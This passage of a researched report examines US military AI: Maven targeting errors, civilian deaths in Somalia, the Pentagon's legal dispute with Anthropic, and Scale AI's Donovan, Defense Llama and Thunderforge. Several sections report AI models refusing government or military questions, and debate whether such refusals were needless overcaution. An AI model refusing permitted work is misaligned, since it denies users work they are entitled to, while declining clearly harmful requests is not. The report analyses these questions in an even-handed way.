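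Even a simple rule could help with a case like Minab, such as holding any proposed first-day target whose latest imagery was more than two years old until someone obtained a new picture. A language model could also compare documents about the same site and flag contradictions for an analyst, for example if one record described a naval facility and another mentioned painted walls and a soccer pitch.

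To do this, the model would need access to both records. If Palantir connected the new checks only to the main target database, they would depend on the same faulty source as the earlier reviews. The checks would be much more useful if they had access to the system that held the 2019 note. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. That check would be more independent, although public maps can also be wrong or out of date.

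The software would still miss some errors. If a school had moved into a former barracks last month and no connected source mentioned it, the software would find no contradiction. False alarms could also overwhelm the staff. If a list contained 1,000 targets, two of them wrong, and the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, staff would have to investigate about 50 false alarms to find at most two real errors. With only a few minutes for each alert, they might start dismissing them.

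The new checks may also encourage the overreliance described by officials cited by Bloomberg. Staff would have more reason to expect Maven to find bad data, and might look less closely at targets that carry no warning. To prevent this, the military would need to test how many errors the checks miss and tell users the result. Palantir may have had no contractual duty to find faulty intelligence in February, but it now supplies software for that purpose. By November, civilian protection had become a focus of its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

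### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven's introduction

One strike cannot show whether Maven generally makes targeting safer or more dangerous for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis Airwars produced with the news site The Intercept, attempts to examine a larger number of strikes from US operations in Somalia. It concerns early computer vision, years before the military added language models to Maven.

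Manson reports that the military introduced Maven's algorithms at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures. The last row is calculated from them.

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
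|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

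Maven could have contributed to both changes, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up targeting. But shortly before Maven was introduced, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. It also allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes, and the military made greater use of private contractors. These other changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without AI.

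The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a narrower claim than the title could suggest, which is that AI caused the increase. The data support his conclusion, but they are also consistent with a modest benefit from Maven that the looser rules outweighed. Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without AI because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

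The counts are also uncertain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so collection methods may have changed during the second period. The same page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions, apparently since 2007. The two minimums in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104 in just four years, so his count probably includes alleged strikes with weaker evidence of US responsibility.

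The military's figures were far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that by February 2020, Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports of American and allied attacks in the first half of 2019 alone, which had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

According to Manson's book, the software's first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. These figures are not specific to Somalia, where the models may have done better because developers first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

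A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war and that the US military was now better prepared to fight precisely. Bot Mutiny quotes the statement, which contains no accuracy figures or casualty data. Palantir had not yet joined the project when the military first brought the algorithms to Somalia, so it was not responsible for them.

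Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is better known. In 2019, during the US raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is correct, the software found a real vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it. Similarly, the record used at Minab had the building's location right but its use wrong.

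In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said publicly that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for a series of strikes in Iraq. Airwars describes this as the first such US statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. If the military disclosed whether it used AI in each strike, researchers could compare civilian harm from strikes with and without AI under the same rules of engagement.

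## The replacement of Claude in Maven

On February 27, 2026, the day before the first strikes on Iran, the government ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude within six months. Officials and anonymous sources disagree about whether Maven met that deadline. Two federal courts have issued opposite rulings on the legal measures the Pentagon took against Anthropic.

### How Claude reached the Pentagon

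Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and the model then reached military users through partner companies' software. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on these platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, but did not run it afterwards and could not see what users typed.

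In July 2025 Anthropic also signed a two-year agreement directly with the Chief Digital and AI Office, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. Claude's use in Maven seems to have depended on a separate arrangement with Palantir. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, later referred to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". If that contractor was Palantir, cancelling the July agreement would not have removed Claude from Maven.

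The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier until the dispute. Its counterintelligence agency granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the court found no sign that the department had identified a supply-chain risk before March 2, 2026.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

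Neither exclusion covered the work that public accounts describe Claude doing in Maven. Summarizing Iranian messages is not surveillance of Americans, and producing a list of targets for an officer to review and approve is not autonomous warfare, provided the officer really makes the decision. The policy would have applied if an agent had chosen a target and sent the order by itself, which no public account describes.

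The dispute began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work. When the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to it in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, which made it harder to grant one company an exception.

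Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the exclusions in emails to Michael. He objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds, saying Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about people's movements, and a model could assemble them into a profile of each person, so a promise to stay within the law would not meet his concern.

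The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier any say over operations. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its exclusions. If that is accurate, the offer would have allowed exceptions to an absolute ban, but the military would have had to wait for a company's answer before making a decision. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

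Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

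Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, although Anthropic was to keep supplying the Pentagon during the transition. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products.

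### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky technology suppliers. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and differences between the laws' definitions proved decisive.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
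| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". The government had based its whole rationale on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned that argument and said instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

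Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract and written "I think we are very close here". Anthropic lost only some claims against agencies that had taken no lasting action and its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

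Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. Her preliminary injunction in March had expressly allowed it to move to other providers, so even a complete victory in her court would not have kept Claude in Maven.

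The appeals court had declined in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3.

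The September decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Katsas wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". He nevertheless held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press story on myMotherLode.

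Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority saw no conflict with Lin's decision because the law Lin applied requires an adversary, while the law in this case does not require a bad motive.

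The two courts also emphasized different kinds of restriction. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy was a "purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas relied on the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, which could block a task even if the contract allowed it.

There is little public evidence that the military version of Claude refused government tasks. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused such tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them. The California order describes one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Still, the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting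 down unexpectedly", quoted in Military Times, is reasonable for any model trained to be cautious about weapons.

### The Maduro inquiry and later versions of Claude

Michael's memo also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an account of the ruling by the conservative news site RedState, media reports that Anthropic placed in the record identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro.

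According to RedState, this inquiry brought the dispute to a crisis and led defence officials to ask whether they could depend on Claude during operations. Lin saw less significance in the inquiry. The record before her did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work or had a moral or legal objection. Michael identified no attempt to stop that use of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to it.

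How worrying the question was depends on what Anthropic could have done next. It could not switch off the copy of Claude in Maven, and the government eventually dropped its claim that the company could tamper with a deployed model. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. On this view, the risk came mainly from the model's next version.

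The California record makes that risk look smaller. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one because it can't patch Claude like ordinary software. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model, without Anthropic's supervision, before approving it for operations. If the Pentagon disliked the new version, it could presumably keep the old one, though it would fall behind.

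Testing would not catch every problem, though. If a new version refused one in every 10,000 requests of a certain kind, a tester who ran 1,000 such requests would have only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing a refusal. This supports the majority's caution, but it applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

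At the oral argument in May, Katsas suggested setting aside the fear of a real-time kill switch because there was a more basic concern: "The model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that other companies' models are also opaque. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, emphasized trust instead, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines". That prospect is a better reason for singling out Anthropic, since a company that has refused two uses might refuse a third. But it mainly justifies finding another supplier, which the Pentagon could have done without calling Anthropic a security risk.

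Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to reconsider its ruling. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports its argument that the ruling had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. Anthropic also objected that the majority had excused the Pentagon's procedural failures as harmless, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On November 18 the administration urged the full court to deny the request, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on it, and neither side seems to have announced a settlement. The exclusion therefore still applies to Maven and other Pentagon work, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar Claude from the rest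 of the government.

### When Claude left Maven

The first sign of change came on March 20, when Colonel Arlon Smith, director of the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis, said the Corps would not be using Claude in Maven, according to *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026). He was speaking for one service and citing the new guidance, so his statement does not show that Central Command had stopped using Claude. At about that time, Michael said he could not easily turn on other models in classified systems. By June, Cameron Stanley's declaration in the gas-turbine case indicated that Grok was handling some of Maven's workflows, but not that Claude had been removed.

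On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that all the "Maven Smart Systems or Palantir work" had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But anonymous sources told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven in late September. The Pentagon confirmed on October 5 that the use of Claude had ended. Six days later Palantir's Shyam Sankar said "It's already been replaced" and that the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

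Michael and the BBC's sources may have meant different things. A headquarters could have switched its main chat assistant to GPT in June but left some older functions on Claude because nobody had retested them. An official might count that headquarters as finished, while an analyst who used one of those functions would know that it still ran on Claude. Different commands or networks could also have switched models at different times.

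Michael may also have overstated the progress. He spoke before the appeals court ruled and had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could manage without Claude. The October confirmation fits the BBC's account slightly better, though it may have marked the end of the remaining classified work rather than a change in Maven.

If Michael was right, Maven had probably moved off Claude by early July, a little over four months after Trump's order. If the BBC's sources were right, the change took about seven months and overran the phase-out period. By Michael's figures, the Pentagon as a whole missed its September 1 deadline, since about a tenth of the classified work was still on Anthropic's models nine days later. Lin's injunction may have complicated the schedule.

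### The models that replaced it

Sankar said the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so customers can run their own copies. Application builders on the platform choose which model to use. Claude no longer appears to have a single successor in Maven, and two functions that look alike on screen may use models from different companies.

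Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any developer can fall behind its competitors. With several models, losing one supplier would also not leave the platform without a model. But using several requires more testing. If a command has 40 functions and wants each to work with any of four models, it has 160 combinations to check, and must recheck 40 of them whenever one developer releases a new version. Anyone investigating a bad summary would also have to know which model wrote it.

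The public evidence about the models' quality is mostly Michael's impression. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them", though speed is not evidence of accuracy. He cited no test, number of users or type of task, and did not say which version of Claude they had used. The Pentagon probably had little reason to install newer versions of Claude after ordering its removal, so users may have compared a recent OpenAI model with an older Anthropic one.

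The evidence on the other side is also weak. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Another US official told Vincent anonymously that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. However, he attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where users can't build agents or connect the chatbot to their email, so the comparison provides little evidence about the models and none about Maven.

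Sankar's claim of no operational impact is just as hard to assess. In the same interview he said that planning 1,000 strikes for one day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person could do it in four hours, but he did not compare Claude with its successors. A useful comparison would give the models the same set of old intelligence questions and count their errors and omissions, but the Pentagon has not published one.

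### What the usage terms could limit

Maven kept working after it lost its original language model, which supports Palantir's claim that its software is model-agnostic. But the switch was far from immediate, and may have taken around four months even by Michael's account.

The episode shows that usage terms are a weak limit on military AI, because Anthropic depended on its customers to obey them. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguard could not intervene. If a command had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, the company would probably have learned of it only from a partner or the press. In the Maduro case, an executive raised Claude's use with a software vendor, which suggests that Anthropic's knowledge was indirect.

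Anthropic's terms restricted the Pentagon only while it had no alternative to Claude. In February, Claude was the only large language model working on the Pentagon's classified systems, which helps explain why Hegseth considered compelling Anthropic to supply it. Refusing his demand was expensive for Anthropic, which told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its Pentagon-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

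The exclusions do keep Anthropic from supplying Claude for autonomous weapons, and the dispute publicized a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed in a contract. But they don't stop the Pentagon from building such weapons with another company's model. Hegseth would defend that outcome, since he argued that the President and the American people, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, but claimed the right not to sell its product for two purposes.

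Open-weight models weaken a developer's position further. A licence may set conditions, but the customer already has the model and can keep running it after the developer objects. The developer of a closed model can at least withhold the next version.

If the appeals court's decision stands, it may also affect what developers build into their models. Every major commercial model refuses some requests, and under the majority's reading, training a model to refuse can count as manipulation. The Pentagon would still have to decide that a particular supplier posed a risk serious enough to exclude it. But a developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to remove both contractual restrictions and trained refusals, including refusals that might have stopped a careless or unlawful request.

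## Scale AI's Donovan: document analysis and planning assistance

Like Palantir's AIP, Donovan is an orchestration platform that lets customers switch between language models. Scale AI designed it mainly for reading documents, while Maven's users work from a map of detected objects. Most of the public material on Donovan comes from Scale and mainly describes searching large collections of reports, answering questions about them and drafting new text.

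### Questions, citations and databases

Users first gather files into a "knowledge base", according to Scale AI's *Donovan Quickstart Guide*. The files can be reports, slides or tables, and Donovan can also connect to cloud storage such as SharePoint. Users must give each file a classification label. They then choose a language model and type a question in ordinary English. One conversation can draw on up to ten knowledge bases.

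According to an older Scale AI developer guide, Donovan splits each document into short passages and converts them into embeddings so that it can search by meaning. To answer a question, it passes the closest matches to the model and marks which passage each part of the answer comes from. Users can click a citation to open the source.

Citations make answers easier to check, but they cover only the passages the search found. Suppose page 12 of an engineers' report says a bridge can carry 70 tonnes, and page 31 says flood damage has cut that to 20. If the search returns only the first passage, the model will cite it correctly, and an officer who opens the citation will find the figure there but won't discover the mistake without reading on to page 31. Users can also ask a question without selecting a knowledge base, in which case the model answers from its training and there is no source to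 open.

Donovan can also query outside databases. As Scale AI explained on the product's first anniversary in 2024, it turns a question into a request that the other system accepts, then puts the result into prose. Translating the question can introduce errors. If an analyst asks which ships left a port last week and the model requests the past seven days, the database will return accurate records for the wrong dates.

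Users can also select an area on a map and ask only about that area, or set up a report template with questions that the model answers again as new data arrive. Scale said these templates cut work from hours to minutes but gave no measurements.

### Agents and a choice of models

Donovan lets customers build agents without writing code. Scale AI's product page, *Donovan*, shows a sample agent instructed to act as a military intelligence analyst and always cite its sources. The agent draws on collections including GDELT, a public database of events reported in the news. Donovan retrieves passages, a second program sorts them by relevance, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B writes the answer. The sample answer reports escalating activity and three flash points. An analyst would need to know that GDELT tracks news coverage, because a rise in reported events can mean that more journalists have arrived.

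Scale also offers ready-made agents. One extracts locations from intelligence text, and another drafts operational reports from mission data. A third, called Artillery Capabilities, has the description "Analyze capabilities and produce mission announcements", which is too vague to show whether the agent helps choose weapons.

In a sample comparison on the page, Llama 3.1 70B has a "hallucination rate" of 14 percent, against 24 percent for a smaller Google model. The numbers may only be illustrative, and Scale doesn't define the rate there. If it means the share of answers that contain an invented claim, an analyst who asked Llama 50 questions would get about seven such answers.

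Scale AI's *Donovan Changelog* shows that the company has also added descriptions of Claude 4, Amazon's Nova and models from the French developer Mistral. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic, so its own copies of Donovan should no longer include Claude.

Scale AI's *Chat with Datasets*, an older set of instructions, gives an example of a bad prompt, in which the user tells the model to act as a squadron commander and write an operations order for next week's deployment. The guide warns that the order would probably be inaccurate or nonsensical unless the model could consult related documents. Its example model has only about 7 billion parameters. Current models would write a far more convincing order, but they would still have no information on which aircraft were under repair unless someone supplied the records.

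### Defense Llama

On November 4, 2024, Scale announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for military and intelligence users. The same day, Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from its ban on military uses of Llama. Scale offered the adapted model only through Donovan, according to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024).

Scale built Defense Llama because ordinary commercial models refused many military questions, even on secure networks with approved users. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, said an officer in an exercise who got the answer "seek a diplomatic solution" would slam the laptop closed.

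Scale AI adapted Llama through supervised fine-tuning, further training on examples of good answers, using material from military doctrine, the law of war and Pentagon policy. It also used human feedback, in which people show the model the kind of response they prefer, to teach it the tone of the intelligence agencies' style guides. Tadross said that an informal, social-media tone did not inspire confidence. But a professional tone can also lead users to trust a wrong answer.

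Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama to DefenseScoop in Donovan, which displayed it beside another company's model. The first prompt was a question about which munition a planner should select to destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian facility. Defense Llama's long answer listed factors to consider, including the target's hardness, its distance from civilian facilities and the time available. The other model's response contained an apology, a statement that the question was outside its scope and a suggestion to look elsewhere.

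The second prompt was about the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. The other model refused again, while Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs on missiles, cyber warfare, terrorist groups and naval forces. Tadross said the answer matched what Iran had done.

Scale reasonably objected to the second refusal, since an intelligence analyst needs to be able to ask about Iran's tactics. But the demonstration mainly showed that Defense Llama answered more questions. Scale chose the prompts, and DefenseScoop did not report which munition the model recommended or whether an independent expert checked the answer. On the first question, the other model's refusal might have been more useful than a confident wrong answer, because the planner would then have gone to a specialist.

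### The munitions advertisement

Scale's website showed a similar exchange, which The Intercept (2024) showed to weapons experts. A hypothetical user asked which JDAMs would suit an F-35B fighter for destroying a reinforced concrete building with as little collateral damage as possible. A JDAM is a guidance kit that turns an unguided bomb into a precision weapon. Defense Llama suggested three guided bombs weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds.

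Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb-disposal technician, found factual errors in the answer. It gave the wrong warhead designation for two of the bombs, and the United States has no 500-pound penetrating bomb. He also objected to the question because the user had insisted on a JDAM and on destroying the building, which ruled out the weapons that forces generally use to limit collateral damage. The user had described the building only as concrete, and Ball said advice on that basis was worthless.

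In 2024, Wes Bryant, a retired US Air Force targeting officer, said the munition is only one of many factors in limiting collateral damage, and that a team of experts normally works towards the decision together. He was sure that no American targeting cell was using such a model to choose weapons, and said anyone who proposed it would be "laughed out of the room". He based this on his own experience, without knowledge of every unit.

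N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, doubted that a specialist would ever ask the question. He thought the answer would be more dangerous if the user were an analyst without munitions training, who would be less likely to notice the errors. This risk is more serious than the wrong designations, which Scale could have corrected. A well-designed assistant would have prompted the user to say what the building was, what stood next to it and why they wanted a JDAM.

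Scale replied that the image only showed that a customized model can respond to military questions. A spokesperson called it "ridiculous" to claim that a hypothetical website example represented the deployed model's output. After The Intercept's inquiry, the company added the caption "for demo purposes only". It did not answer when asked whether Pentagon customers used Defense Llama in this way.

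The reply is fair about the model's accuracy, since an invented answer in an advertisement doesn't show how well the model performs. By DefenseScoop's account, the answer in the live demonstration was also more careful. But Scale used nearly the same question in the advertisement and the demonstration, so it clearly meant to present choosing munitions as a suitable use of the product.

Defense Llama is now mostly of historical interest. Scale's Donovan page still lists it as available to customers, but the samples there run on newer general-purpose versions of Llama. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* advertises custom models built on Llama 3 instead of a single named product. One of its headings is "Target Analysis", but the text below it is about how an adversary might attack an American base and how to counter the attack. Government versions of commercial models, such as Claude Gov,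 have also reduced the need for a specially adapted Llama because they loosen the restrictions that led Scale to build one.

### Customers and contracts

Scale introduced Donovan on May 10, 2023, announcing that it was deploying a language model for the 18th Airborne Corps, the headquarters that had helped develop Maven. Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network* repeated the company's claim that the model was the first on such a network. Seven weeks later, Scale AI's webinar notice *Donovan* (2023) called it "one of the first".

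Potomac Officers Club's *Scale AI Deploys Donovan Platform on Classified Government Network* says Donovan was to take in live orders, situation reports and intelligence reports so that staff without coding skills could use them. The webinar notice said Donovan was taking in more than 100,000 pages of live data and could generate summaries and courses of action. All these descriptions come from Scale, and none includes how often the corps used Donovan or for which decisions.

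Two later agreements are easy to confuse because each was worth about $100 million and they came less than a month apart. The first was an Army research contract of August 2025. HigherGov's contract record *W911QX25DA011* reproduces the Pentagon's announcement of a $99,490,983 award, with work due to finish by August 2030. Donovan does not appear in the record. The contract covers data, models, applications and short engineering projects for the Army Research Laboratory (HigherGov, 2025). The Army had committed only about $2.3 million at the time of the record.

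The second was a five-year agreement with the Chief Digital and AI Office, which Scale announced that September. It made Scale's products available on networks up to top secret, with Donovan as the tool for analysts and operators, according to *From Prototype to Production*, which Harris (2025) wrote for the company. But the first project under the agreement was a $40.7 million commitment to prepare data for AI, about 40 percent of the original ceiling, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025).

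In May 2026 the office raised the ceiling to $500 million. Tadross said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first agreement (Bloomberg Government, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) lists parts of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps among the customers. They can order any Scale product, including image labelling and computer vision, without a new competition. Neither the ceiling nor the customer list therefore shows how widely the military uses Donovan.

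| Date | Agreement or deployment | Maximum value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Donovan for the 18th Airborne Corps | Not disclosed | Scale's announcement |
| August 2025 | Army research contract | $99,490,983 | Pentagon announcement, reproduced by HigherGov |
| September 2025 | Agreement with the Chief Digital and AI Office | $100 million | Scale's announcement, shared first with Axios |
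| May 2026 | Higher ceiling for the same agreement | $500 million | Scale's announcement and Tadross's interview |

Scale was still maintaining Donovan in 2026. The platform's documentation had reached version 2.0.51 by April, and Scale was offering Donovan on its product page in late November. Between August and November, the company changed "AI agents" on that page to "Super Intelligence (SI) Agents". Much of the surrounding text stayed the same, so the new name is not evidence of a more capable product.

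Meta was already an investor in Scale when Defense Llama appeared. In 2025 it bought a much larger stake, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. These changes have had no documented effect on Scale's defence business. Meta's competitors supply some of Donovan's models and might object to selling through a company that Meta partly owns, but none appears to have withdrawn for that reason. The Pentagon signed its $100 million agreement with Scale after the investment and later raised the ceiling fivefold.

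### How close Donovan comes to a strike

Donovan's best-documented functions belong near the bottom of the five-step scale:

| Function | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and report templates | 1 | Scale's manuals and product pages |
| Extracting locations from intelligence text | 1 | Product page |
| Answering questions from reports, maps and databases | 1, or 2 if the data concern the current battlefield | Scale's manuals and product pages |
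| Drafting courses of action | 4 | Scale's 2023 webinar notice |
| Suggesting munitions | 4 | 2024 demonstration and advertisement |
| Agents connected to other systems | Depends on the system and its permissions | Product page, with no military example |

None of these descriptions includes proposing or ranking enemy targets, which would be step 3. The munitions example skips to step 4 because the user has already chosen the building. The courses of action could be for anything from moving supplies to attacking an airfield. Scale has since taken on theater planning through a separate project, Thunderforge.

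No public account describes Donovan being used to nominate a live target or plan an actual strike. Tadross told DefenseScoop in 2024 that users at combatant commands already had access to Defense Llama, but he would not name the units or networks. Scale also said the model was "available for integration" into command-and-control systems, which doesn't mean anyone had integrated it.

Donovan could still influence a strike indirectly. An analyst might use it to summarize reports about a warehouse and copy the summary into a target folder. The validation board would see the summary but might not know that a model had drafted it. The military would have a record of the model's role only if the analyst kept the link between the folder and the Donovan conversation.

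## Thunderforge: agents for theater planning

With Thunderforge, Scale AI is trying to move from searching documents to planning whole campaigns. On March 5, 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit announced that it had given Scale a prototype contract for software in which AI agents test military plans in simulations. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to be the first users. Nearly all the public information comes from the unit, the commands and Scale, and it is more about what the software should eventually do than about results.

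### The contract and its aims

The unit expected the first deployments to support campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*. These tasks don't require anyone to choose an individual target, and would include planning a sequence of operations, deciding which bases get scarce air-defence batteries, and judging whether the command is getting closer to its goals.

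Scale leads the project and Microsoft supplies language models. Sources differ on what the defence company Anduril contributes through its Lattice software. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* calls Lattice a data-sharing system, while Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) describes it as infrastructure for modelling and simulation. It may do both, since a simulation needs data on where forces are. The announcement did not give the contract's value, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*. Futurism's *AI Agent of Warfare* cites a CNBC report that it was a multimillion-dollar deal.

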